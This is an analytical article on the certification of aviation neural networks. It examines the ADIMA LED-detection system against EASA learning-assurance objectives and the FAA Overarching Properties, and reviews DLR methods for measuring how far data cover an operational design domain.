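Luettig and colleagues appear to have tested the autoencoder on the same data they used to set its error limits, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new devices.

Basora and colleagues first chose the false-alarm rate they were willing to accept. They then ran their autoencoder on calibration data and set the limit so that about 1% of the errors lay above it. For n errors and an accepted rate α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 1,000 errors and a rate of 1%, this is the 991st smallest. The error on a new input from the same distribution then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit.

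A developer could set ADIMA's limit in the same way. With 80 LEDs that the autoencoder had not trained on and an accepted rate of 5%, the limit would be the 77th smallest error. For a rate of 1%, the limit would have to be the 81st smallest error, so the developer would need more than 80 LEDs, and at least 99 for the formula to work.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration errors are independent. Basora and colleagues warn that theirs are not, because the windows come from continuous recordings. Errors on twenty curves from one LED are not independent either, so the calculation for ADIMA has to count LEDs instead of curves.

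They also had to control the false alarms of the classifier that detects faults. It gives each window a probability of a fault, and a single odd window could trigger an alarm. The software therefore adds up how far the probabilities exceed 0.75 and raises an alarm only when the sum passes a second limit. (The published formula also subtracts an allowance of 2 at each step. This would keep the sum at zero forever, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the program must scale its numbers differently.)

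They chose these settings to keep false alarms at or below 5%. The rate was 3% on the first set of test recordings and 6% on the final set. Basora and colleagues presume that it rose because the final set contained a much smaller share of faults, but that would not by itself change a rate measured only on healthy recordings. Chance alone may explain the difference. The 3% was two false alarms in about 60 healthy recordings, and a detector with a true rate of 6% would produce two or fewer about 29% of the time.

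The detector missed about a third of the faults in both test sets. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.92 would have reduced the false alarms from 21 to one but raised the share of missed faults from about 30% to 40%. Setting the threshold from an accepted false-alarm rate is better than setting it by eye, because a reviewer can check whether the system meets the rate. But this method does not limit the number of missed faults, so a reviewer would still need separate evidence that ADIMA recognises broken LEDs and foreign devices.

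The strength of that evidence depends on which foreign inputs were tested. Basora and colleagues made 27 artificial ones by shifting and distorting existing recordings, and their autoencoder detected all of them. They caution that real foreign inputs may look more like normal data. All their other data are simulated too, and they kept only three of the ten fault types because the others overlapped too much to tell apart. ADIMA's motors and empty ports, whether real or simulated, are similarly easy cases because their curves look nothing like an LED's.

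### A green LED and a warm yellow one

The robustness test was meant to show that ADIMA works at different temperatures and with different cables, and it revealed two mistakes that the earlier tests had missed.

The temperature data included the green LED that the autoencoder accepted even though it was a different type. Luettig and colleagues do not explain why its curve resembled that of a blue LED, but it was probably made of the same material, indium gallium nitride. Many newer green LEDs use this material and need about 3 volts, while older ones often use gallium phosphide and need about 2 volts.

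This green LED appears to be the only LED of an unknown type in the reported tests, and the autoencoder failed to reject it. The LED seems to have been included by accident. Three different people collected the training, test and robustness data, and the person who collected the robustness data may have picked up a different green LED. A mechanic replacing a broken light could easily fit a different LED too.

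The mix-up also left a gap in the temperature test. If the test included only one LED per colour, and the green one was the wrong type, nobody tested the known green type at different temperatures.

The classifier also misread some yellow LEDs at higher temperatures. An LED's voltage typically falls by about 2 millivolts per degree, so warming it from 25 to 65 °C lowers the curve by about 0.08 volts. Yellow LEDs usually need slightly more voltage than red ones, so a warm yellow LED may look like a cooler red one. This would also explain why the autoencoder's error hardly changed with temperature, since a small error means only that the curve resembles that of some LED in the training data, possibly one of a different colour.

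If the curves coincide, more training data will not help, because the network cannot distinguish a warm yellow LED from a cool red one by the curve alone. It would need the temperature as an additional input. The test went up to 65 °C, but the operating domain extends only to 60 °C, so any mistakes at or below 60 °C are failures under conditions in which ADIMA is required to work.

### Conditions without test data

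The tests left out the coldest part of the operating domain. The article also gives inconsistent ranges for both cable length and temperature. It gives the cable range as 0 to 0.8 metres in one place and 0.2 to 1 metre in another. These may describe the same test, since the first range refers to additional cable and the setup may have included a fixed lead of 0.2 metres. No similar explanation reconciles the two temperature ranges.

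Luettig and colleagues report no measurements at different humidities or pressures, and no tests of combined conditions, such as an aged LED in a warm cabin. Ageing and heat both change the curve, so the classifier may misclassify an LED when both apply, even if it recognises that LED under each condition separately.

The assurance argument also lists cable breaks as a condition that ADIMA must recognise. The simulated empty ports resemble a cable that has broken completely. A partly broken cable, which still carries current but adds resistance, is harder to recognise because it may shift the LED's curve only a little.

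Another claim in the argument is that adding 10% noise to the data does not affect performance. The table that links each claim to its evidence has no entry for it. It is also hard to believe for the complete system. Ten percent of a 2-volt reading is 0.2 volts, while the error limit for an intact LED corresponds to only about 0.03 volts. An autoencoder that compresses the whole curve into two numbers cannot reproduce much of this noise, so ADIMA would probably report an intact LED as faulty or unknown.

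The motors were the only real foreign devices that the team deliberately tested. The same avionics modules can also connect to sensors and bus systems, but the reported tests include neither. A sensor whose voltage rises with current as an LED's does would be a much harder test than another 20 motors.

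## What aviation authorities ask for, and where ADIMA fell short

Aviation authorities had no finished rules for neural networks when Luettig and colleagues in Stuttgart assessed ADIMA, so they compared it with two proposals for what such rules might require. One is EASA's 2024 concept paper, a long list of objectives for the developer to meet. The other is the Overarching Properties, a framework supported by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the developer argues that a system has three general properties. ADIMA fell short of both because the team could not show that the ODD was complete or that the data were sufficient.

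### EASA's W-shaped process

Aircraft developers usually picture their work as a V. They go down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code, then back up through tests, checking each level against the requirements they wrote on the way down. EASA extended the V into a W to include data management and training.

In ADIMA, the first descent leads from the requirement to identify LED colours, through the ODD and the collection of curves, to training in Python. The first ascent consists of checking the data and the trained networks. In the second descent, a script converts the networks' weights into C code for the avionics module. On the second ascent, the team tested that code on a PC, then on the module with live measurements, and finally in the complete system. The second descent and ascent matter because a network that works on a PC may fail on a module that measures less accurately.

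EASA calls the evidence from this process learning assurance. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes it as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software, and names the definitions of the concept of operations, the OD and the ODD as central to it. The developer uses the ODD to decide which data to collect. Luettig and colleagues point out that, for a neural network, these data replace the detailed written requirements that programmers work from in ordinary software. A mistake in the ODD is therefore a mistake in the specification, and testing the network on data from the same flawed ODD will not reveal it.

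EASA describes the second issue of its concept paper as a first usable set of objectives, not as definitive guidance, although the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. Objective DM-08 bears most directly on the domain and the data. As Luettig and colleagues quote it, the applicant should verify the data to confirm that the ODD and the data sets for training, validation and verification are appropriate.

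For an ODD with temperature and cable length, DM-08 thus requires the developer to confirm both that these are the right parameters with the right ranges and that the measurements suit them. Thorough measurements of these two parameters would not show whether the ODD is missing another.

### ADIMA's compliance record

Luettig and colleagues sorted the objectives into those they had covered, those they had not, and those they considered not applicable. They covered DM-01 to DM-07, along with many objectives on training and implementation. (The record is not entirely consistent. The table of covered objectives includes LM-01 to LM-08, while LM-03 and LM-04 are also on the list of uncovered ones.)

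The ADIMA team left thirteen objectives uncovered, including DM-08 and DA-03. Seven, including DM-08, do not apply at level D, so they are gaps only for the emergency lighting. The team says the others require plans and procedures outside the scope of a research project. Some objectives also require independent checks at levels A and B, which the team could not provide. The article does not explain which reason applies to DA-03.

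The group tried to separate the work by having different people collect the training, test and robustness data. But the person who collected the test data also did the analysis and implementation. Independence should prevent a developer who knows the test data from adapting the software to it, even unintentionally.

The exemption for level D is also questionable. Someone certifying the cabin version would not have to confirm that its ODD and data are appropriate, although this version can also mistake a motor for an LED and start a fire. Luettig and colleagues found little difference overall between what EASA asks for at levels A and D, but for ADIMA that difference includes this confirmation, on which the rest of the evidence depends.

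They judged all the objectives on human factors, ethics and explainability not applicable, since ADIMA does not interact with the flight crew. This is reasonable for most of the ethics objectives but less convincing for human factors, because mechanics read ADIMA's maintenance messages and replace LEDs in response.

The reason also covers only part of explainability. EASA's concept paper distinguishes explanations for people who use a system during operation from those for people who develop it or analyse it afterwards. An engineer trying to find out why ADIMA misread a warm yellow LED would need the second kind. Elsewhere in the article, Luettig and colleagues propose explainability methods to look for unintended behaviour in the networks.

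ADIMA does not quite fit EASA's 2024 concept paper, which covers only AI systems at levels 1 and 2. These levels, which are separate from the design assurance levels A to E, describe a system's relationship with its human user. They range from level 1, where the system assists a person, to level 3, where it operates with little or no human intervention. Luettig and colleagues classify ADIMA as level 3B because the crew never sees it. They conclude that the guidelines suit systems that advise pilots and cannot fully apply to one as small as ADIMA.

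### "How much is enough?"

Luettig and colleagues say they lack reliable methods for meeting DM-08. They think it is clear how to check that test data are separate from training data, although ADIMA's validation curves came from the same LEDs as its training curves. They find it much harder to collect data that reflect the entire ODD and suit actual use, and ask "how much is enough?"

One developer might take a single measurement in each of the 25 combinations of temperature and cable length, and another might take 1,000 in each. Both could claim to have confirmed that their data are appropriate. One inspector might accept the 25 measurements, while another might reject even the 25,000 because they all come from the same LED. Developers need to know which data will be accepted before they collect them, while they can still buy more LEDs.

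EASA (2026) presented a paper to aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September. It suggests that they ask applicants, among other things, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how representative the data sets are. These are the right questions, but the paper gives no numerical threshold for an acceptable answer.

EASA has also supported its guidance with a research project called MLEAP, which studied practical ways to assess whether data are complete and representative, and whether a network generalises to new inputs. Luettig and colleagues cite its finding that theoretical bounds on generalisation can be misleading. A developer therefore cannot simply calculate from a network's size how well it will perform on LEDs that were never measured.

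### The Overarching Properties

The FAA has taken a different route, working with individual applicants to gain experience before writing detailed guidance. The Overarching Properties came from a working group that collaborated with the FAA and NASA. The three properties are:

- **Intent:** the written definition of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what people want from it.
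- **Correctness:** the implementation does what this definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For example, an airline wants ADIMA to recognise red LEDs in any cabin, but the developer writes a requirement only for 20 to 25 °C. Software that meets this requirement satisfies correctness but not intent. If the software also labels a motor as a red LED, that behaviour is not in any requirement, so to satisfy innocuity the developer has to show that it causes no unacceptable harm.

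Under the framework, the developer writes an assurance argument for each property, with no prescribed method for demonstrating it. A small system can therefore have a short argument about its own risks, without dozens of objectives for pilot displays. The drawback is that the developer cannot be sure the proposed evidence would be enough until the authority agrees.

### The argument for a complete domain

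For ADIMA, the part of the argument about the ODD belongs to intent. Luettig and colleagues argue that the defined behaviour is correct and complete if the ODD is correct and complete, the data satisfy the ODD, and the accuracy within it is 100%. The claim about the ODD rests on four premises.

One premise lists factors that can affect the electrical measurements. As evidence, the article cites its data analysis and the tests with different temperatures and cables. These tests show that the listed factors were worth considering, but they varied only temperature and cables, so they could not reveal other factors.

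The next premise is a list of factors that can affect the model's performance. For this, the article refers to its system description, which covers the operating concept, hazards and architecture but contains no such list. The list may be in the project's repository, which holds the complete evidence.

Another list is meant to contain the factors that do not affect ADIMA's result. The evidence for it includes the same temperature and cable tests, in which the classifier misread some yellow LEDs when they were warm. Temperature therefore cannot go on this list without an explanation of those errors.

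The last premise is that the remaining parameters are defined, including their ranges and distributions. The article again cites its system description, but the ODD printed there gives limits for current and voltage and no distributions.

Even if the team corrected all of this, the conclusion would not follow. If nobody thought of the production batch, the ODD would be incomplete even though all four premises were true: every factor on the first two lists matters, every factor on the third is harmless, and the developer has defined all the remaining parameters properly. The argument would need another premise, that the lists contain every factor that matters. This premise is almost the same as the conclusion and needs its own evidence.

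The physics of an LED could provide some of that evidence. To a good approximation, its voltage at a current I is

V = (nkT/q) ln(I/I₀) + IR.

T is the temperature of the LED, R is the resistance in series with it, I₀ and n are properties of the individual diode, and k and q are physical constants. I₀ also changes strongly with temperature. Anything that influences an intact LED must act through T, R, I₀ or n. For example, a long cable and a corroded contact both increase R, so the network cannot distinguish their effects on the voltage.

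A developer could therefore specify the ODD as ranges for T, R, I₀ and n. The specification would then cover a new batch or an unexpected kind of ageing, provided the values stay within their ranges. The developer would still have to measure enough LEDs to determine those ranges and account for errors in the port's measurements. This would not work for a camera, since no short equation describes every possible image.

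The branch about the data has a similar weakness. There, the team claims that the data represent the ODD because it split them randomly, both parts have the same distribution as the ODD, and it measured each device 20 times. A random split of any large data set produces two similar parts. If all the LEDs were measured at 22 °C, both parts would contain only measurements at 22 °C, and their similarity would not show that the data represent a cabin at 50 °C. The team would have to state the distribution of the ODD before comparing the data with it.

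### The defeaters

Luettig and colleagues looked for the doubts their argument could not answer and marked them as defeaters:

| Doubt | Claim it undermines |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can validate that the ODD is complete. | The ODD is correct and complete. |
| Rare combinations of conditions are hard to define and to find data for. | The data represent the ODD. |
| It is unclear which model parameters and analyses are enough for a reviewer. | The requirements for the model are complete. |
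| The developer may have overlooked a kind of foreign device. | The system can handle inputs from outside the ODD. |
| No metric shows when there are enough test data. | The tests show that the implementation is correct. |
| Unintended behaviour may have causes that nobody has identified. | The networks do nothing harmful beyond their requirements. |

The developer has to claim that the ODD is complete, that they have overlooked no device, and that they have identified every cause of unintended behaviour. Each claim covers a group whose members nobody can list, so a test can disprove it with one counterexample but cannot prove it.

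The published argument has other gaps that more work could close. One premise is that the autoencoder identifies altered devices, such as aged LEDs, "with a false negative rate of x", but nobody has set a value for x. Without a permitted rate, a reviewer cannot judge whether labelling 16.5% of aged LEDs as new is acceptable.

The team also provides no evidence for the premise about monitoring, which is supposed to detect changes in the ODD and the data distribution over time. If monitoring showed, for instance, that the airline had started to buy LEDs from a new batch, the developer could retrain the networks, but changing certified software triggers a new certification, which takes time and money. The ODD therefore has to account for changes over years of service as well as the conditions on the day of certification.

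### The same properties for runway alignment

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, apply the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system with a much less predictable input. The FAA published their report in July 2026 but notes that it is not FAA policy. Their system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assign the system to level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

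They use networks that other researchers trained on images from a flight simulator. The images show one runway from a camera on the right wing of a small Cessna, in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under an overcast sky. The published errors show what happens when lighting is missing from the training data (lower is better):

| Training images | Error on afternoon images | Error on night images |
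| --- | --- | --- |
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.7 | 15.7 |

A developer who forgot to list lighting as a parameter and collected all the data in the afternoon would see an error of 3.3 and have no reason to expect 68.9 at night. The network trained on 179,327 images from all four conditions does much better. But these images all show the same simulated runway, so good results on them are weak evidence about performance on other runways. None of the images come from the nose or left-wing cameras.

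Paul and colleagues define foreseeable operating conditions as the external and internal conditions of use, "encompassing all known normal and abnormal conditions". They say customers, safety engineers, system engineers and regulators should all help the AI engineers specify and audit these conditions, each at the level of detail they need. This makes it less likely that a factor is missing. For ADIMA, an airline's purchasing department might have mentioned that it changes LED suppliers every few years.

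They still expect the conditions to be unbounded in most practical cases, so the network may always meet a normal input that it has not learned and answer wrongly. They count a wrong answer as a failure condition whenever it could contribute to a failure of the larger system. Because the network cannot detect its own mistake, they allow another component to handle it. In their example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

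This helps if the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on one landing in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on the same landing only once in a billion landings. But if one landing in 10,000 is on a wet runway at night that misleads all three, they will be wrong together at least that often. If they also agree on the wrong position, the flight management system announces nothing. Luettig and colleagues warn that nobody has shown how to keep learned components independent, so standards need to examine whether the usual benefits of redundancy apply to them.

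ADIMA could not use this solution directly, because each module measures only its own LEDs and has no second estimate to compare with the first. It would need a different safeguard outside the networks, such as a limit on the current.

The runway argument depends on several assumptions about the rest of the aircraft. The cameras must prepare images in exactly the same way during development, final testing and flight. Other engineers must verify this preparation and how the flight management system responds to wrong estimates. An input filter must reject images unlike the training data, much as ADIMA's autoencoder rejects motors. Paul and colleagues list the definition of such images as an open question.

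The authorities also require separate data for developing the network and for its final check, and the teams doing each must not share their data. This is stricter than ADIMA's random split. However, both data sets must reflect the same foreseeable operating conditions, so a condition missing from the specification could be missing from both.

One of their requirements is that training data include "all known" variations that can affect the network's output. A developer can check the data against a list of these, but the requirement does not cover unknown variations. Paul and colleagues leave the quality of this requirement outside the scope of their report. They also do not supply the evidence for their argument's premises, and they leave efficient testing of whether data are representative to future work.

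### Checklist or argument

EASA's list makes it difficult for developers to leave out a topic that reflects badly on them. A developer who has not checked the ODD has to mark DM-08 as uncovered, as Luettig and colleagues did. But developers can mark it as covered after a poor check, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code alone how good the check was.

The argument for ADIMA gives a reviewer more information. It shows which lists are supposed to make the ODD complete, so the reviewer can look for a factor missing from all of them. Luettig and colleagues found several of the argument's weaknesses while writing it. A less candid team could have written the same premises and left out the defeaters, leaving a reviewer to find them alone.

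The two approaches would work better together. An authority could keep DM-08 as a mandatory objective and require a written argument as the evidence for it. The reviewer would then see that the developer had addressed the ODD and why they believed it was complete. The authority would still have to set how many LEDs or batches to test, or an accepted statistical method for deciding, as the rules for landing in poor visibility do. Luettig and colleagues call for similar guidance on machine learning.

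### The rules in late 2026

EASA has started to turn its concept papers into regulation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA says the proposal is meant to support the use of AI in the areas of aviation that the Act identifies and to provide a framework that could later extend to other areas.

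Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to the regulations for each area. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second.

In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper. It adds level 3, which includes systems that, like ADIMA, run without a human user. EASA also extended the paper to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

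In 2024, Luettig and colleagues reported that a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was still developing an industry standard, ARP6983. It was meant to guide developers from defining the ODD through selecting data to the finished system, at first only for less critical uses of supervised learning. It could therefore suit ADIMA's cabin lighting sooner than its emergency lighting.

In July 2026, Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were still considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards cannot cover. In their approach, developers use the properties to certify the neural network and can use either the properties or the established standards for the conventional software and hardware. A company certifying ADIMA this way could use DO-178C for the Recorder and the Allocator, but it would have to agree with the FAA on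 what counts as enough evidence for the autoencoder and the classifier.

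## Collision avoidance: calculating how much of the domain the data cover

EASA does not say how much data is enough, but researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have developed ways to calculate how much of an ODD a data set covers. Their test case is a set of neural networks that help aircraft avoid each other. These networks do not detect connected devices, but like ADIMA's, they take only a few numbers as input. A developer can therefore divide each input's range into intervals and count how many of the resulting cells contain data.

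The networks imitate ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system that uses precalculated data to give pilots advice such as "climb". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* reports that these data are difficult to store on certified avionics hardware, so researchers use neural networks to compress them. The compression loses some information, but a hybrid design with a "safety net" can keep the advice correct. Developers can also compare the network's output with the right answer in the original data. ADIMA's developers have no such reference and must measure an LED to learn its curve.

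The DLR researchers use a simplified version with two parts. The vertical part, VCAS, has five inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The horizontal part, HCAS, has seven inputs, including the distance, the bearing and both speeds.

### Deriving the parameters step by step

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* sets out five steps for defining an ODD. The developer first describes who will use the system and for what, then specifies the OD. Next, the developer splits the system into functions and marks those that machine learning will perform. The developer then derives the ODD from these results and finally uses it to choose the network's inputs.

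For ADIMA, the first step might include recording that mechanics replace broken LEDs with whatever the airline has in stock. The OD would then have to state which replacements the system accepts, and the ODD would have to include the range of voltage curves they produce. This makes it harder to lose a known parameter between the aircraft and the network. But if nobody mentions replacement LEDs in the first step, the later steps can't trace them. In the collision avoidance case, the method produced a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use, but that does not show that its list of parameters is complete.

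*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* has a name for what happens when a parameter is missing. It sorts the data a network may meet into categories according to their position in the ODD. For an LED detector specified for 10 to 60 °C and up to one metre of cable, the categories would look like this:

| Category | Meaning | LED example |
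| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | inside the ODD | 25 °C, 0.5 m |
| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | 60 °C, 0.5 m |
| Corner case | several parameters at their limits | 60 °C, 1 m |
| Outlier | outside the ODD | 70 °C, 0.5 m |
| Inlier | inside the ODD only because of a data error | 5 m of cable, recorded as 0.5 m |
| Novelty | inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing | 25 °C, 0.5 m, LED from an unknown manufacturer |

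The paper's example of novelty is a network used during take-off that receives only the altitude and the Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The speed of sound rises with air temperature, so the same aircraft speed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. If all the training data came from cooler days, the network may give a response on a hot day that suits a different situation, even though both inputs are within their ranges.

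The paper warns that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty data in operation, because if it could, the developer would already have made the relevant feature a parameter of the ODD. This is too pessimistic for LEDs, because ADIMA's autoencoder can reject an unusual curve even if nobody has identified the cause. But this works only if the missing parameter changes the curve enough, and the autoencoder accepted the green LED of the wrong type. The paper's main remedy is therefore a thorough search for parameters during development, followed by an analysis of data from service.

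### Inferring the domain from recordings

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives the ODD from recorded conditions instead of asking experts for its limits. Each recorded condition has an affinity of 1 at its own position, and the affinity falls with distance. A new condition belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity to all the recorded conditions reaches a threshold.

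Suppose a developer has recorded LEDs at 20 and 24 °C, and a temperature's affinity to each recording is exp(−d²/8), where d is the difference in degrees. At 22 °C, the affinity to each is 0.61. The method combines them as 1 − (1 − 0.61)², which is 0.85. At 30 °C, the combined affinity is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD includes 22 °C and excludes 30 °C.

An ODD built this way can have holes, unlike one defined by a list of ranges. Christensen and colleagues tested this by removing all VCAS recordings in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of their closest point. The ODD derived from the remaining data wrongly accepted 4.2% of the conditions from the removed region. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the same data, wrongly accepted 54.7%.

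Christensen and colleagues also compared the derived ODD with the known one, using 622,110 recorded conditions for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. They set the threshold so that it should exclude at most 10% of further recordings from the same source. More than 99% of the test conditions that the derived ODD accepted belonged to the known ODD. But the derived ODD accepted only 59% of the conditions in the known VCAS domain and 46% in the known HCAS domain. They explain that the recordings contain no conditions from large parts of the known domains.

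More recordings of the same kind would not have increased coverage. At the lowest threshold, the derived ODD accepted 63% of the known VCAS domain, whether it was based on all 622,110 conditions or a random 5,000 of them.

The method can only use recorded parameters, and it excludes any that never varied. The other aircraft flew level in every VCAS recording, so Christensen and colleagues left its vertical rate, which was always zero, out of the calculation. The resulting ODD therefore cannot reject an encounter with a climbing aircraft. Similarly, if all the LEDs came from one production batch, ADIMA's ODD would not include batch as a parameter.

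Christensen and colleagues also caution that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes any unsafe conditions in the data and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded. They intend the method to support experts, and a developer still needs expert knowledge to judge which unrecorded conditions the system will meet in service.

### Checking the proportions

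*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop for meeting EASA's demands for representative and complete data. The developer first checks representativeness and adds data until each parameter has the right distribution. The developer then checks completeness and, if required combinations are missing, adds data and returns to the first check, because the new data change the proportions.

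Matching the temperatures expected in service while also covering combinations of other conditions can require a lot of data. Suppose 10,000 LED measurements match the expected temperatures, with 100 of them (1%) above 50 °C. These 100 lack many combinations of cable length and age, so the developer adds 1,000 measurements above 50 °C. Such measurements now make up 10% of the data, and restoring their share to 1% would take another 99,000 measurements at lower temperatures.

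Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness because they think that data added later to correct the proportions would invalidate a completeness check. But adding measurements doesn't remove existing ones, so if one measurement per combination is enough, a complete data set stays complete. It would then make more sense to check completeness first. A developer could also avoid alternating between the two checks by keeping two test sets, one with the proportions expected in service and one with every required combination.

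To check the proportions, the developer needs a target distribution for each parameter. Stefani and colleagues prefer to take it from real operations, followed by reference simulations, a physical assumption, and finally experts or standards. If none of these is available, the developer marks the parameter as undefined. For ADIMA, an airline's records of cabin temperatures would be a good source. For the collision study, the researchers relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

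EASA's concept paper names the chi-squared test as one way to compare data with a target. The test squares the difference between the observed and expected count in each interval, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. Suppose the other aircraft should be above in 50% of the rows but is above in 50.1%. With 10,000 rows, the total is 0.04, far below the 3.84 at which the test usually rejects the data. With 1.97 million rows, the size of the DLR data set, the total is 7.9 and the test rejects the data, although the difference is still only 0.1 percentage points. The test also assumes that the rows are independent, but many are successive moments in the same simulated encounter.

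Stefani and colleagues found that the test rejected every parameter, so they used two other measures. If P is the target share of an interval and Q is the observed share, these are

D = Σ P ln(P/Q) and V = √(Σ (Q − P)²/P).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and V is Cramér's V, and both are zero for a perfect match. For example, if a cabin should be cold in 10% of the data, mild in 80% and hot in 10%, but the actual shares are 1%, 98% and 1%, then D is 0.30 and V is 0.45. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating a D of at least 0.5 or a V of at least 0.4 as a failure, so these data would fail on V but not on D. They describe the limits as engineering guidance, since EASA sets none.

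Their results for the simulated encounters were:

| Parameter | Target | Intervals with data | D | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCAS: relative altitude | normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| VCAS: own vertical rate | normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| VCAS: time to closest point | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS: distance | uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| HCAS: bearing | uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
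| HCAS: relative heading | uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| HCAS: other aircraft's speed | uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| HCAS: time to closest point | uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Relative altitude shows why counting filled intervals is not enough. The data fill almost 90% of its intervals, but most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads out to 2,800 feet. Stefani and colleagues concede that this mismatch may be partly due to a poorly chosen target, because real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences.

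The excellent results for time are weak evidence too. Time to the closest point falls by about one second every second, so a simulation that records at regular intervals produces a nearly uniform distribution of times whatever the aircraft do.

The values in the V column do not seem to follow from the published formula. When two distributions are close, D should be about V²/2. For the HCAS distance this gives 0.0002, but the published D is 0.0236, about 100 times as large. The numbers would fit if the program had also divided by the number of intervals minus one, here 99, before taking the square root. Undoing this division would raise V for the relative altitude from 0.17, which Stefani and colleagues rate as good, to 1.67, a clear failure. The percentages of filled intervals are also odd, because they should be whole numbers when there are 100 intervals.

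None of this determines whether the data set is adequate, because Stefani and colleagues require data in every interval before they accept either measure as valid. Four of the eight parameters do not meet this requirement.

### Counting the combinations

The distribution check looks at each parameter separately. If half the LED measurements are taken at high temperature and half with a long cable, both parameters may match their targets even though no measurement combines the two. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, by the same DLR team, addresses this by defining a data set as complete only if every relevant combination of parameter intervals contains at least one data point.

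For VCAS, they cut the relative altitude into 100 intervals, each vertical rate into 32 and the time into 60, and the previous advice has nine possible values. Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 combinations, which is too many to simulate one by one, so the method reduces the number before counting:

1. Combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. VCAS has so few that the team skipped this step.
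2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, from physics or from data.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety.
4. Cut each parameter into intervals, with finer ones where small differences matter more.
5. Count the combinations that contain data and list the missing ones.

The team achieved the largest reduction by holding two parameters fixed. They did not vary the previous advice, and they gave the other aircraft's vertical rate a single interval because that aircraft always flew level in the simulations. This left 192,000 combinations, 0.35% of the original number. Covering all of these would provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing or descending aircraft.

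The team also removed combinations in which the aircraft cannot get close enough for a near collision, which the team counts as a vertical separation below 100 feet. An aircraft in the study can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. An aircraft that is more than 633 feet above or below the other ten seconds before the closest point therefore cannot come within 100 feet vertically in time.

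Their removal of encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically is also harder to justify. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the other and descending slowly, with 30 seconds to go. If the network wrongly advises a climb, the aircraft could climb into the other one's path. The method therefore excludes a state in which wrong advice could cause a collision, although the team says it discards no safety-relevant combination.

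These two rules reduced the number of combinations from 192,000 to 76,416. The data covered 6,455 combinations before the reduction and 2,001 after it, so coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62%. The team had collected the data for earlier experiments, without planning for coverage. Stefani and colleagues appear to have used the same 1.97 million rows, in which each VCAS parameter, considered separately, had data in 64% to 100% of its intervals. A developer who reported only those percentages would make coverage look much higher than it is.

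The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage, because the team can turn each entry into a new simulation. Adding a simulation takes little work, but to fill a gap for ADIMA, someone would have to obtain an LED of the right age and batch, attach the right cable and heat it.

### An LED port with six parameters

Suppose a developer lists six parameters for a port like ADIMA's: four colours, five temperature bands, four cable lengths, four age classes, three production batches and two module types. There are 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,920 full combinations.

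Pairwise coverage is less demanding. It requires every pair of values to occur in at least one test. For example, "yellow" must occur with "50 to 60 °C" and with "batch 3", but not necessarily with both at once. Stefani and colleagues link this kind of coverage to EASA's objective LM-16. Colour and temperature give 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, colour and cable length give 16, and all 15 pairs of parameters give a total of 199 pairs of values. The full VCAS grid has 19,280 pairs of values, compared with 55 million combinations.

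Each test of the LED port covers 15 pairs of conditions. For example, a test of a new yellow LED from batch 3 at 55 °C, with a long cable and a type A module, covers yellow with 55 °C, yellow with batch 3, a long cable with type A, and 12 other pairs. At least 20 tests are necessary because each colour has to occur in each temperature band, and a well-chosen plan covers all 199 pairs in 20 tests. Changing one condition at a time from a standard set-up takes 17 tests to try every value and covers only 95 pairs.

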